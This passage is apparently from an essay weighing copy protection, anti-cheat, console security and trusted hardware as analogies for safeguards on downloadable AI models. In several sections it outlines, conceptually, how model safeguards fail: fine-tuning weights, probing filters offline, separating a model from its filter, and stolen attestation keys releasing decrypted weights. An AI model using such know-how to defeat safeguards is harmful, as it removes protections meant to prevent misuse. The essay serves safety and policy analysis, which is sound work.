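Nobody can observe the same game both cracked and uncracked, and comparing cracked games with uncracked ones would mislead if crackers went for the best sellers first. Volckmann relied on the fact that the timing of cracks appeared random. The technology site TechSpot reports that, among games that interested crackers, popularity, price, genre and style of play did not predict how soon a game was cracked. If the timing is close to random, the revenue of games still uncracked in a given week is roughly what the cracked ones would have earned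 without the crack.

WN Hub's *Study* (2024) gives Volckmann's estimates of how lost revenue depends on when a game is cracked. A game cracked in its release week earns about 20% less overall than if the protection had held. The loss is about 5% if the crack comes after six weeks, and close to zero after twelve. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* quotes Volckmann as seeing "little justification to employ Denuvo long-term".

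Press accounts differ on what his overall averages measure. HotHardware's *Study Claims Quick Denuvo DRM Cracks Will Cost Game Publishers Big Money* quotes him as finding that Denuvo protects a mean of 15% and a median of 20% of total revenue. Heise describes the same figures as the shortfall of cracked games over their first twelve weeks. HotHardware's version is probably safer because it uses the study's own words.

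The weekly estimates fit a simple pattern. Suppose a crack costs the publisher a fifth of whatever the game would still have earned. A loss of 20% at release and 5% at six weeks then implies that a quarter of the revenue is still to come at six weeks, so the remaining revenue halves every three weeks. For a crack that arrives after t weeks, the share of total revenue lost is

20% × 2^(−t/3).

At twelve weeks this gives 1.25%, which is consistent with "close to zero". The formula only summarizes three rounded numbers, but it shows why the loss fades. A crack takes the same share of the remaining sales whenever it appears, and fewer sales remain as time passes.

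The estimates call for caution because eighty-six games is a small sample, and failing to find what predicts cracking does not prove that nothing does. If crackers favoured games that were selling unusually well, those strong sales would lead the study to understate the loss from cracking. Every game in the sample had Denuvo, so comparing them cannot show how many customers stayed away because of it. Publishers also chose which games to protect, so the result may not apply to small games that few people want to pirate. The sample ends three years before the first of the new bypasses.

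### A protection certain to fail

Take a game that would earn $50 million if nobody ever cracked it, and apply the formula.

| Crack appears | Share of revenue lost | Revenue lost | Saved, compared with a crack at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 20% | $10.0m | None |
| After 3 weeks | 10% | $5.0m | $5.0m |
| After 6 weeks | 5% | $2.5m | $7.5m |
| After 12 weeks | 1.25% | $0.6m | $9.4m |

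Suppose the protection costs $1 million in fees, programmers' time and annoyed customers. A publisher that knows it will fail after six weeks still comes out $6.5 million ahead. If the protection will either last six weeks or be cracked at release, the publisher breaks even when the chance of lasting six weeks is 1/7.5, or about 13%.

After twelve weeks, further protection can save at most about $0.6 million. Denuvo reportedly charges publishers by the month or for each activation, which would give them a reason to drop it at about that point. Several publishers have removed Denuvo from older games, including *Monster Hunter World* and *Resident Evil Village*.

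The bypasses of 2026 make copy protection look like a worse purchase, though perhaps still worth something. Suppose a bypass appears at release but is so unpleasant to use that the publisher loses only half as many sales as it would to a clean crack, and a clean crack follows at six weeks. The publisher loses half of $7.5 million in the first six weeks and $2.5 million afterwards. The total is $6.25 million, which is $3.75 million less than it would lose if a clean crack were available from the start. The figure of one half is invented, and the advantage shrinks as bypasses become easier to use.

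### Delay for a released model

Delaying piracy is valuable to a publisher because a game loses value quickly. A developer might hope for a similar benefit from a safeguard in a released model that takes skilled people several months to defeat, but a model that can help someone make a weapon is just as useful to that person in its second year.

Suppose that an unlocked copy of a model would cause a steady amount of harm, H per month, until month T, when defences are good enough to make it harmless. If somebody breaks the safeguard in month t, before T, the total harm is

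H × (T − t).

If defences arrive in month 24, a safeguard broken in month 1 allows 23 months of harm, or 23H. One that holds six months longer cuts this by about a quarter, to 17H. By comparison, six weeks of delay saved the games publisher three quarters of its loss. If defences arrive in month 7, the same six-month delay prevents all the harm. If they never arrive, the harm starts six months later and continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

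Delay is therefore most useful when people are already working on a defence. Software companies might need a few months to fix the kind of flaw that a model is good at finding, and firms that make DNA to order might need longer to screen customers better. Early access to the model could help them, which is an argument for releasing it with a safeguard that will hold for a while rather than keeping it secret until the defences are ready.

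A newer model could also make a break matter less. Once anyone can download a better model with no safeguard, breaking the old one adds little, but the world is no safer. The old model's developer can truthfully say that its model no longer makes a difference, and the newer model's developer may have used the same argument about its competitors. Delay is a real gain if defences catch up in the meantime, but if it ends because the ability is available elsewhere, it mostly changes who is responsible for the harm.

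A model developer would also find it harder than a game publisher to know how much delay its safeguards had provided. Publishers can estimate from earlier games how fast sales will fall, and crackers usually announce their successes. Somebody who unlocks a model to hurt people has good reason to keep it secret, and the developer has no server that would reveal it. The attacker can also wait. *Marvel's Midnight Suns*, from 2022, was among the last games to be cracked in April 2026, and by then its publisher had presumably made nearly all the money it would make from the game. Someone who downloads a model today can likewise keep the file until better tools for unlocking it appear.

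### Ideal obfuscation and its impossibility

Denuvo's obfuscation came with no proof of how long it would last. Cryptographers have studied whether a stronger kind could come with a guarantee. This matters for models because obfuscation might prevent users from separating a model from its filter. The developer would combine the two into one program that runs the model, checks its answer and returns the answer only if it passes. The user could run this program but not extract the model from it.

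The ideal is a "virtual black box". Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a paper they first presented in 2001, require two things of an obfuscator O that turns a program P into O(P). The new program must compute the same function as the old one. And anything that somebody can efficiently compute from the text of O(P) must also be something they could efficiently compute by giving P inputs and reading its outputs. In symbols, for every efficient attacker A there must be an efficient simulator S, which can only question P, such that

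|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]|

is negligible. (The simulator also knows the size of P.) Under this definition, possession of the file gives the attacker nothing beyond the ability to use it. A downloaded model would reveal no more than a hosted one that answers the same questions.

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for all programs. The core of their proof uses two small programs, C and D. C contains two secret numbers, a and b, and returns b if its input is a and 0 otherwise. D takes a program as input, runs it on a, and returns 1 if the result is b and 0 otherwise.

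Someone who can only give inputs to C and D and see their outputs will practically never guess a if it is 128 bits long, because it then has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. To this person, C looks just like a program that always returns 0. D also returns 0, because the person has no program to give it that turns a into b.

Someone who has obfuscated copies of both programs can give their copy of C to D as an input. D returns 1, so they learn that C is not the program that always returns 0. The questioner could not find this out, because they had only answers to questions and no program text to give to D. Better scrambling cannot prevent the owner of the copies from learning this, because the copy of C must still turn a into b to remain the same program.

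The full proof merges C and D into one program and makes the leak much worse. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and which most modern cryptography depends on. Under that assumption, there are programs whose original source anyone can recover from any working copy, however scrambled. Yet people who can only choose inputs and see the outputs learn practically nothing about the source. The result still holds if the obfuscated program occasionally gives a wrong answer. Under further common assumptions, it also holds for shallow circuits of threshold gates, which add up their inputs and switch on above a certain total, much as simple artificial neurons do. So restricting the obfuscator to programs that resemble neural networks is not enough to avoid the theorem.

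But Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as "somewhat contrived". They designed it to reveal its secret when run on its own code, and nobody has a reason to build a language model like that. The theorem rules out a universal method with the ideal guarantee, but it leaves open whether some method could hide a particular model and its filter well enough. Barak and colleagues suggested looking for weaker definitions that might still be useful.

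### A weaker guarantee

One of these is indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient test can tell which of them an obfuscated file came from. For example, one program might double a number and the other might add the number to itself. For two decades it was uncertain whether this could be achieved on solid foundations. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave a construction whose security follows from assumptions that cryptographers had already studied and generally believe.

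The guarantee means that the method hides whatever any equivalent program of the same size could hide. Suppose the filtered model has a safe version, written so that no one could separate the filter from it. If the developer pads its own plain version to the same size and obfuscates it, the result is indistinguishable from the obfuscated form of the safe version, so the developer gets the benefit without having to find that version. The guarantee doesn't ensure that a safe version exists, and nobody knows whether one does for a given model.

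It is not feasible for now in any case. The known constructions increase a program's size and running time so much that they remain theoretical, and a language model already does billions of calculations for each word. Denuvo keeps its overhead tolerable partly by protecting only selected parts of a game. That would be hard to do in a model, because the same weights help produce both the dangerous answers and the refusals.

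Less demanding forms of scrambling suit games better than model weights, because game crackers must understand a good deal of a program before they can remove its protection. A model's weights are already almost impossible for a person to read, yet people fine-tune them anyway, because the training procedure adjusts the numbers without anyone needing to know what each one does. Making the weights harder to understand therefore achieves little unless it also makes them harder to train.

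Even ideal obfuscation would leave a downloaded model less protected than a hosted one, because users could search offline, unmonitored and for as long as they liked, for requests that the filter fails to catch. It would also prevent honest users from fine-tuning the model or studying its weights.

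## Anti-cheat software in online games: a client watched by a server

Somebody who cracks a single-player game can play it offline and never deal with the publisher again. A cheater in an online game still needs the publisher's server, because the match and the opponents are there. The publisher can't control what runs on the player's computer, but it can choose what data to send, check what comes back and ban cheaters it catches.

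### Monsters, herbs and walls

Koster's 2008 essay, *How to hack an MMO*, describes an early mistake in the fantasy game *EverQuest*. The server sent each player's client the position of every creature in the surrounding zone. Players with altered software could map them all and see from far away when one had reappeared. Koster says they could also see what the creatures carried and pick out the ones worth killing. A reader replied that players could see only the items in a creature's hands. Koster was almost certain he had seen more, though possibly in a test version.

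Leaving a distant creature off the screen was an advisory control, because the creature's position was already on the player's machine. Encrypting the messages would not have helped much, because the player also had the key, as Bob did with his film disc.

Koster's other example is a game in which players look for small herbs among other plants. The challenge is spotting them, and a program can do that instantly if the client's data shows which plants are herbs. In Koster's secure version, the client's data is identical for real and fake herbs, and only the server records which are real, so altering the client doesn't help a player find them.

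Cheating through movement needs a different remedy. To keep play smooth, the client moves the player immediately, and the server may check only that no one has moved too far too fast. Koster explains that players can get through walls when such checks are loose. The server has to keep its own record of each player's position and act on that, as the careful shop did with its own price list.

Designers can therefore make decisions on the server and withhold information that players shouldn't see. In practice they often do both only partly, to save bandwidth and keep the game fast. Even done fully, these measures don't stop a program that aims at a visible opponent, because the server has to send that opponent's position and the program does the player's job faster and more accurately. Koster thought that a game run entirely from the server could not test quick reactions or sharp eyes, and he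 doubted that players would give those up.

### Hiding opponents in Valorant

Shooting games have a harder version of the *EverQuest* problem, because an opponent may come round a corner at any moment. Cheaters exploit this with wallhacks, programs that show opponents through walls. Another reader of Koster's essay suggested encrypting positions and sending the key only when the player was entitled to see them. Koster doubted that the key could arrive in time.

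For *Valorant*, a shooter for two teams of five, Riot Games instead limited what the server sends to each player. Paul Chamberlain, who led its anti-cheat work, describes a system called Fog of War, which he adapted from the company's older game *League of Legends*. Before each update, the server works out which opponents a player could see. It sends nothing about the others, so a wallhack can't reveal them.

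Chamberlain's prototype drew one line from the player's viewpoint to the centre of each opponent. If something blocked the line, the server withheld the opponent, even when a head or an arm was showing. Opponents appeared too late or stayed invisible. Ten lines worked better than one but still missed some cases. He then enlarged the box around each moving opponent by

speed × look-ahead time,

where the look-ahead time is longer than the expected network delay. If an opponent runs at 5 metres per second and the server looks 0.2 seconds ahead, the box grows by a metre. The position then reaches the client just before the opponent comes into view. A wallhack can still show the opponent during that short interval.

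The final version replaces the lines with a table. Riot divides the map into small cells and calculates in advance which cells are visible from which others. During a match, the server only has to look up the two players' cells. If any part of one is visible from any part of the other, the server sends the position, so mistakes reveal slightly too much instead of making opponents invisible.

The prototype used half the server's working time and cut its updates from 128 a second to 64. The table and some smaller savings reduced that share to less than 2%. Withholding information also caused bugs. An opponent who was defusing a bomb might appear to be standing idle, because the client had never received the message that the defusing had begun. Riot's engineers built a general system for bringing clients up to date, which Chamberlain says was possible only because security work had started early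 in development.

He reports that Fog of War drastically reduces how long clients have opponents' positions, but he gives no figure for the reduction or for its effect on cheating. PC Gamer's *Valorant's war against cheaters escalates as aimbots and wallhacks appear* reports that during the game's first public test, one player had made opaque poison clouds transparent and another seemed to be using an aimbot, a program that aims automatically. Fog of War couldn't have prevented the aimbot, because an aimbot needs only opponents that the player can see.

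### From Warden to the kernel

Publishers also try to detect cheating programs on the player's computer. Blizzard's Warden, which ran alongside *World of Warcraft*, examined the game's memory, the code of other running programs and the titles of open windows. It compared them with a list of known cheats and reported any match to Blizzard.

Koster pointed out that Warden was in the enemy's hands too. Somebody could alter it or feed it false information, and people had already written programs to watch what it did. Blizzard responded by making many versions of Warden and encrypting its reports. Koster saw this as an arms race and thought the server ultimately had to guard against everything Warden looked for.

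Later anti-cheat programs moved into the kernel, the core of the operating system. Windows prevents ordinary programs from freely reading each other's memory, but kernel software can access any program's memory. Windows normally loads kernel software only if it has an approved signature, which gives a signed anti-cheat program an advantage over an unsigned cheat. However, the University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* says cheat makers commonly get into the kernel through flaws in other companies' approved software. Vanguard, Riot's anti-cheat program for *Valorant*, went further and started with the computer, so that it was running before a cheat could load.

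In all these cases, players own the machine but do not use all the control this gives them. Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) observe in *Anti-Cheat* that cheat sellers need products ordinary customers can install, and that few customers would replace Windows with an altered version. The publisher can therefore rely to some extent on Microsoft's restrictions, though a determined enough owner could remove them.

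Several games released since 2025 also require protections that operate before Windows finishes loading. Secure Boot lets a computer start only with software that has a trusted signature. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that stores keys and can record what the computer loaded. *Battlefield 6*, *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* and *Highguard* require both. Call of Duty's *Ready for Launch* (2025) says that *Black Ops 7* also uses remote attestation, in which the chip signs a report for a server to check.

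EA, the publisher of *Battlefield 6*, doesn't present Secure Boot as a complete defence. "It can be circumvented, everything can," the community manager EA_Leeuw wrote in an update on the game's first month, adding that attempts to get round it leave signs that EA can detect. EA's anti-cheat team was tracking 190 cheating products and their sellers. Of these, 183 had reported failures, detection or downtime since launch. EA estimated that cheaters had affected about 2% of matches in the first week.

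That estimate comes from EA's own data, part of which is unreliable. EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026), an August update, attributes the figure's gradual rise to players reporting highly skilled opponents, especially vehicle crews, who weren't cheating. EA changed the calculation. It also ended an exemption for players with faulty TPMs because cheaters had been exploiting it. By then 98.76% of current players met the requirements, but that percentage excludes anyone who had given up because their computer couldn't comply.

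### Objections from players

A program in the kernel can read almost anything on the computer, so players have to trust the publisher not to misuse that access. On remote attestation, Sims notes in *Microsoft's new gaming anti-cheat could ping your PC to the cloud* that some players may not want their computers to contact Microsoft at every startup, and that it is unclear whether harmless software might fail the check.

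Kernel software can also do more damage when it goes wrong. In 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, which has the same kind of kernel access as anti-cheat programs, disabled millions of Windows computers. In *Watching the Watchers*, Collins, Muench and Chothia (2025) found that Vanguard disables part of Windows's own kernel protection so that its traps can work. But they also found that anti-cheat programs block several flawed drivers that criminals have used to attack businesses, and they rate anti-cheat among the best software defences in use.

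Other players can't take part at all. Some older computers lack the necessary hardware. *Battlefield 6 Secure Boot Requirement Blocks Players After Beta, DICE/EA Respond* (Kicevski, 2025) reports that the game's technical director admitted it "sucks" that some computers don't qualify. Publishers' requirements also usually exclude Linux, because users can freely modify the operating system. In 2022 Tim Sweeney, head of Epic Games, said that his company wasn't confident of controlling cheating across so many possible kernels, according to PC Gamer's *Highguard requires Secure Boot and Easy Anti-Cheat to run*.

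Publishers have since made some concessions. Game8 reports that Activision told *Call of Duty* players that the start-up checks stay inactive during play. On computers that pass six security checks, Vanguard can now load only when needed, according to Windows Forum's *Windows 11 Anti-Cheat Compared* (2026). In October 2026 Epic announced a Linux version of its anti-cheat software that will run only alongside a protected game and needs no kernel driver of its own. Tom's Hardware's *Epic introduces an improved version of anti-cheat for Linux* reports that the software will still require Secure Boot, a TPM and a signed kernel, which some users will dislike because they chose Linux for full control of their computers.

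These changes limit when the software runs and how much access it has, but players still have to trust the publisher's account of what it does. Epic Games' *Awesome Gaming on Linux Without Cheating* (2026) describes a better arrangement, in which the operating system prevents tampering with the game and keeps the player's data away from the anti-cheat software and the game company. Epic says attempts to build this have not been widely adopted so far.

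### Measuring a defence by the price of beating it

Publishers' claims about their anti-cheat software are hard to check, but cheat sellers advertise their prices, which Collins and colleagues used to judge the defences of eleven popular shooters. They found 80 websites selling cheats, mostly hosted in Europe and North America, and collected detailed prices from 21 of them. Cheats were available for every game, usually by subscription, at about $10 to $240 a month.

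They then ranked the defences without using the prices. They wrote 14 tests that imitated parts of what cheats do, ran them in each game and noted whether the anti-cheat software blocked the attempt, shut the game down or banned the account. Stricter penalties improved a game's rank. For 37 days they also recorded whether nine sites listed their cheats as working.

| Game, strongest defence first | Where the anti-cheat software runs | Average share of time cheats worked |
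|---|---|---|
| *Valorant* | Kernel, from start-up | 50% |
| *Fortnite* | Kernel | 70% |
| *Battlefield 2042* | Kernel | 88% |
| *Rainbow Six Siege* | Kernel | 83% |
| *The Finals* | Kernel | 83% |
| *Overwatch 2* | Ordinary program | 74% |
| *Apex Legends* | Kernel | 77% |
| *Call of Duty: Warzone* | Kernel | 72% |
| *Counter-Strike 2* and *Team Fortress 2* (tied) | Ordinary program | 86% and 100% |
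| *Battlefield 1* | Almost entirely on the server | 98% |

The average price of a game's cheats was strongly correlated with the strength of its defence (0.948, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none). Cheats also tended to work for less time in games with stronger defences (−0.765). A game's number of players had almost no correlation with the price (−0.101), so high prices don't simply reflect a game's popularity.

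With only eleven games, a correlation must reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The main results easily exceed this, but most of the smaller correlations do not, and some of those seem to have the wrong sign. Price and strength of defences are very strongly correlated, yet in the published figures older games have higher prices and weaker defences. This combination is mathematically impossible if all the figures cover the same games.

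The study is also limited because the researchers chose the tests and judged the penalties themselves, and because the figures for working time come from the sellers, who have reason to exaggerate. The tests largely missed defences that analyse behaviour on the server, so *Battlefield 1* may be better protected than its last place suggests. But the prices are useful evidence because neither the researchers nor the publishers set them. *Overwatch 2* outranked two games with kernel software partly because it banned people for lesser offences and required a new phone number for every account.

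The size of the market is much less certain. Collins and colleagues multiplied each site's visits by its average price and by the share of visitors who buy from a typical online shop, which they took as 0.7% to 4%. For the busiest site, with 509,720 visits a month and an average price of $13.80, this gives about $49,000 to $281,000 a month. For all 80 sites, they estimated $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. The true figure may be higher, because payment records from a lawsuit showed that one seller had sold 5,848 cheats for a single game, while their method gave at most 3,699. SecurityBrief UK's *Video game cheat economy grows into USD $8.5bn giant* (2026) reports an estimate, from a company that sells security to games publishers, of $3.5 billion a year for subscriptions alone. This is nearly 50 times the study's upper figure.

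### Why partial protection is worth having

Cheats exist for all eleven games, yet most of their players can still enjoy a fair match. Each cheater spoils only the matches they join. If a share f of players cheat and spread evenly among matches of n players, the chance that a match contains at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

A ten-player match has about a 10% chance of including a cheater when one player in 100 cheats, and about a 2% chance when one in 500 does. Driving away most cheaters therefore removes most of the harm, even if nothing stops the rest. In *VALORANT Anti-Cheat*, Riot Games accepts that it can't stop every cheater at once and aims for a game in which most players rarely, if ever, meet one.

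The publisher can also make cheating a continuing expense. A film needs to be unlocked only once, but an online game keeps changing, and its server can refuse anyone who hasn't installed the latest version. Suppose updates break a cheat k times a month, each repair costs R, and N customers share the bill. If each customer also has a chance q of being banned in a month and would lose something worth L, the average monthly cost of cheating is at least

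kR/N + qL.

Four repairs a month at $5,000 each, split among 500 customers, cost each customer $40. A 50% chance of losing a $70 game adds an expected $35, for a total of $75. These numbers are invented, but the study did record updates disabling real cheats. Half the cheats it was monitoring for *The Finals* stopped working within a day of one update. A few days later, another update strengthened the anti-cheat policy and took five cheats offline for between two days and a week.

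Some publishers now make cheats harder to repair by giving players different builds of the same game. Collins and colleagues explain in their 2025 talk that the software delivers a patch when a player first runs the game and again at fairly regular intervals, so a cheat made for one player's copy may not work on another's. The Darknet paper's "break once, break everywhere" therefore applies less well, because the cheat maker has to produce many versions or find a more general method, which takes longer.

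Bans work only if cheaters have something to lose. Somebody banned from a free game can open another account, so publishers may also record the serial numbers of the computer's parts and block that computer. Some delay a ban so that the cheater can't tell which action led to it. Publishers can also look for cheating in the play data that reaches the server, without examining the player's computer. *Call of Duty* uses models trained on real matches to detect inhuman aiming and odd movement. Cheat makers respond by imitating human aim, which makes the cheat harder to spot but probably less helpful to its user.

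Lawsuits have had mixed results. Selling cheats is a crime in South Korea and China but not in most other countries, so publishers usually bring civil claims. Blizzard lost a copyright case in Germany against the cheat seller Bossland, then won about $8 million in the United States when Bossland didn't defend itself, and Bossland closed. Bungie, the maker of *Destiny 2*, won $6.7 million from one seller. A judge at first rejected its copyright claim against another seller, and Bungie eventually won only about $63,000. By 2024 just one of the sites Bungie had sued still offered a cheat for *Destiny 2*, but all of them still sold cheats for other games.

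### What the developer of a downloaded model keeps

A model developer loses most of these powers when it releases the weights. Without a server, it can't monitor users' behaviour or close their accounts. It may learn of misuse if somebody publishes an altered copy or the police investigate a crime, but that could be long after the harm. A website that distributes models can remove an altered copy, but only from its own pages.

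An altered model never needs repair either, because no update can break it, so k and q are both close to zero in the formula for the cost of cheating. This also makes prices a less reliable measure of a safeguard's strength for models than for games. Cheat sellers can charge every month because their products keep breaking, whereas one buyer of an unlocked model could give it to everyone else.

The closest equivalent to Fog of War is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model before release. But Riot's server updates what each player may see many times a second, while a model developer has to decide once for all users. The developer can't later give the missing knowledge to a vaccine researcher while withholding it from a terrorist, at least not within the same public file.

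The harm from a released model may not shrink with the number of people who misuse it. Rare cheating is tolerable in a game, but if a model could help one person cause a disaster, stopping 98% of those who would try may not be enough. Partial protection makes more sense for smaller, more common harms, such as fraud or harassment, where fewer offenders generally means fewer victims.

The developer can still sue if its licence forbids the use. As with cheat sellers, this is most likely to affect a business that trades openly and has assets to lose. The developer would first have to find out who had broken the licence, without the accounts, payment details and match records that help a games publisher identify a cheater. A claim for breach of licence is also unlikely to deter somebody planning a serious crime.

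## Game consoles, secure chips and encrypted models: clients the owner does not fully control

Anti-cheat software works partly because most players leave Microsoft's restrictions on their own PCs in place. Console makers go further and try to sell a machine whose buyer cannot change what runs on it. The Xbox One is the strongest evidence that this can work. Microsoft launched it in 2013, and people had it at home for more than 12 years before anyone publicly defeated its hardware protection.

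### How a console checks its own software

A console has to block any program its maker hasn't approved, including a replacement for the program that checks for approval. Makers do this with digital signatures. The maker keeps a signing key secret and puts a matching public key in every console. The public key can check a signature but can't produce one, so an owner who reads it still can't sign a program. A DVD player, by contrast, had to hide a secret key from its owner.

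The console then starts in stages:

1. When the power comes on, the main chip runs the boot ROM, a small program that the factory built permanently into the silicon.
2. The boot ROM reads the next program from storage and computes its hash, a kind of checksum.
3. It uses the public key to check the maker's signature on that hash, and stops if the check fails.
4. If the check succeeds, the next program runs and checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system and the game.

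In a chain of trust, each stage of the startup software checks the next stage's signature before running it. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the chip also contains fuses that an update can blow, after which the chip rejects earlier versions. The boot ROM, which runs first, is the weak point in one respect, because nothing checks it and no update can replace it.

A chain like this is easy to get wrong. To save money on the first Xbox, Microsoft sent secret start-up code between two chips unencrypted, assuming the signals were too fast for amateurs to read. That assumption was wrong, and add-on chips that removed the console's restrictions soon followed.

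### The Xbox One

Tony Chen worked on Xbox security from 2011 and helped design the Xbox One with the chip company AMD, according to his Microsoft staff profile, *Tony Chen*. He began explaining the design in public in 2019. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) said that hackers had modified every earlier console to play pirated games, but that the Xbox One had gone close to six years without this happening.

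*Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (3mdeb, 2019), written by engineers who attended, summarizes an October talk on the reasoning behind Microsoft's console security. PC security protects the owner from other people, but console security has to protect against the owner. Makers sell consoles below cost and earn the money back on games, so piracy can threaten the whole business. Since no design could stop an attacker with unlimited money, Microsoft aimed to make hacking a console cost more than ten games, or about $600.

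Microsoft trusted only the console's main chip, whose 28-nanometre parts were too small for an owner to alter at a sensible cost. It assumed that attackers controlled everything else, including the disc drive, storage and working memory. The chip therefore decrypted a game and encrypted it again with a different key before putting it in memory. Each start-up key was available only during the stage that needed it. Updates replaced protected parts of the operating system in full, so a restart returned the console to a known state.

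The 3mdeb summary also says that Chen described people breaking these features with sophisticated tools, after stripping chips layer by layer. This seems to conflict with his claim. Perhaps the work cost far more than $600 and never led to a hack that anyone could use for piracy, but the summary is too brief to confirm this.

Microsoft also planned for failures. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, describes nearly every layer of the system as "disposable". Each layer had its own protection and was tied to keys that changed, so an attacker who defeated one version could not use that version to decrypt the next.

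In 2024, two developers released an attack on the Xbox One and its successors, the Series consoles. De Meo reports in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that it gave control only over the part of the system that runs apps, and that one of the developers said it was not a jailbreak, which would remove the maker's restrictions. Microsoft fixed the flaw and withdrew and blacklisted the app that the attack relied on, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024).

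The boot ROM was the one critical layer that Microsoft could not replace. In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed that he had defeated it and gained complete control of the console. Pure Xbox (2026) reports that the attack works only on the 2013 model, that no software update can stop it, and that it requires several difficult modifications to each machine. KitGuru reports that the later Xbox One S and One X and the Series consoles are unaffected, and that Gaasedelen was more interested in preserving and repairing old consoles than in piracy.

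The protection held for most of the product's commercial life, since Microsoft released the Series consoles in 2020. TechSpot says the practical threat to Microsoft may therefore be limited.

The break is also expensive to repeat on other consoles. Gaasedelen has already borne C, the cost of the first break in the film-disc formula, C/N + c. But every other owner must still buy parts and do delicate work on a console, so c, the cost to each owner, remains high. If that costs $300 and games cost $60, an owner has to pirate more than five games to come out ahead. DeCSS, by contrast, needed only a download. TechSpot mentions speculation that somebody will build an add-on chip to automate the work, which would lower c.

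### What the protection depended on

Microsoft could make the console's parts fit together because it controlled almost everything. It designed the main chip with AMD, wrote the operating system and decided which games to sign. PCs, by contrast, come from many companies. *Hardening with Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a set of slides by a Microsoft security manager, points out that a PC's signed start-up relies on complex code from the computer's manufacturer, in which people had found dozens of vulnerabilities in recent years. The slides also repeat an old Microsoft maxim that a computer is no longer yours if a bad guy has unrestricted physical access to it. Weston wanted to do better, but his goal for Windows covered only attackers with "casual physical access", whereas a console's owner can open the case and spend years on it.

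Xbox owners also had reasons to accept updates. An owner who keeps a console offline preserves its old flaws but gives up online matches and the online shop. According to *Can Microsoft Brick Your Xbox Series X?* (Kasiya, 2026), Microsoft also warns in the software licence that a console may become permanently unusable if its owner tries to get round its technical limits. Microsoft also offered a developer mode that lets people run their own programs. This probably removed one motive for attacking the console, since hobbyists often want to run their own software and don't care about pirated games.

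Other makers have used similar methods with less success. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) reports that a jailbreak of Sony's PlayStation 5 has let players run pirated games, nearly six years after the console went on sale. Barr says the effort intensified after Sony announced that it would stop making discs for new games by 2028. *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* (Mirchandani, 2026) says that somebody reportedly jailbroke Nintendo's Switch 2 about 16 months after it went on sale, with help from OpenAI's Codex, an AI programming tool. That jailbreak still has limitations. But if AI tools make the first break easier, a protection that its designers expected to last ten years may fail much sooner.

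### Attestation and trusted execution environments

Signed start-up controls a machine from the inside but tells a distant server nothing about it. Remote attestation, which a few games now require, supplies that information in four steps:

1. As the machine starts, each program computes the hash h of the next one before running it. A security chip adds h to a register R using the rule R_new = H(R_old, h), where H is a hash function. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so a later program cannot erase the record of an earlier one.
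2. The server sends the machine a random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
3. The chip signs the register and the random number with a private key that never leaves it.
4. The server checks the signature, along with a certificate from the manufacturer showing that the key belongs to a genuine chip. If the register has an acceptable value, the server lets the machine in.

A valid attestation report shows which software the machine loaded, though that software may still have flaws. The server must also be able to withhold something, such as access to an online match or a decryption key, or a bad report has no consequences.

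A trusted execution environment applies the same idea to a single program. The processor sets aside memory that even the operating system cannot read, and encrypts the program's data whenever it leaves the chip. It then signs a report containing the program's hash. A remote party that accepts the report can send the program a secret through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected memory. Cloud companies sell this as confidential computing. A hospital, for example, can process patient records on a rented server without letting the cloud company's software read them.

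With a downloaded model, the user would own the machine and the developer would be remote. The developer would publish encrypted weights and release the key only to a chip running an approved program that contains both the model and its filter. The user could send requests and receive answers, but the hardware would block access to the weights. Software obfuscation cannot yet provide this protection for a model.

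### Attacks on server processors

Academics published three attacks on these environments in the autumn of 2025, all of which required physical access to the server. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the British universities of Birmingham and Durham produced Battering RAM. A team from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Purdue University produced WireTap, and then TEE.fail with the company Synkhronix.

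| Attack | What the researchers showed | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Access to protected data on Intel server processors, and defeat of attestation on AMD ones | About $50 |
| WireTap | Theft of an Intel processor's attestation key, which allowed forged reports | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Theft of attestation keys from newer Intel servers, which also undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, and of signing keys that software was using inside a protected area on AMD servers | Under $1,000 |

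Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind were outside their threat model, the list of attacks that a product is meant to resist. Nvidia excludes them too. This is reasonable for the hospital, which keeps its records in a guarded building and worries mainly about other people's software. But someone who downloads a model may have the machine on their desk, so these threat models exclude the attacker the developer most needs to stop.

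Microsoft, by contrast, assumed from the start that an Xbox owner would attack the memory. Server makers could presumably do more to defend against such attacks, but stronger protection can limit how much memory is covered. Intel protected memory more strongly in an earlier version of its technology for PCs, then gave up some of that protection so that servers could cover far more memory. A large AI model needs many times the Xbox One's eight gigabytes.

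A stolen attestation key is particularly serious because its holder can make an unprotected program appear to be running on a genuine secure chip. A developer's server would then send the decryption key to a program the attacker controls. Once the theft is discovered, the chip maker can revoke the stolen key and the server will reject it, but the attacker keeps any weights already decrypted.

### Models inside phone apps

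Companies have shipped private models to the public for years, inside phone apps that recognize faces or read bank cards. They usually wanted to stop competitors from copying the models. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (USENIX Security 2021), Zhichuang Sun and colleagues examined how well companies protected such models. The researchers collected 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that contained machine-learning models.

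Of those, 41% did not protect their models at all. Where apps did use protection, the researchers recovered the models from 66% with fairly simple techniques. If that rate held for every protected app, the share of apps with recoverable models would be

41% + (59% × 66%) ≈ 80%.

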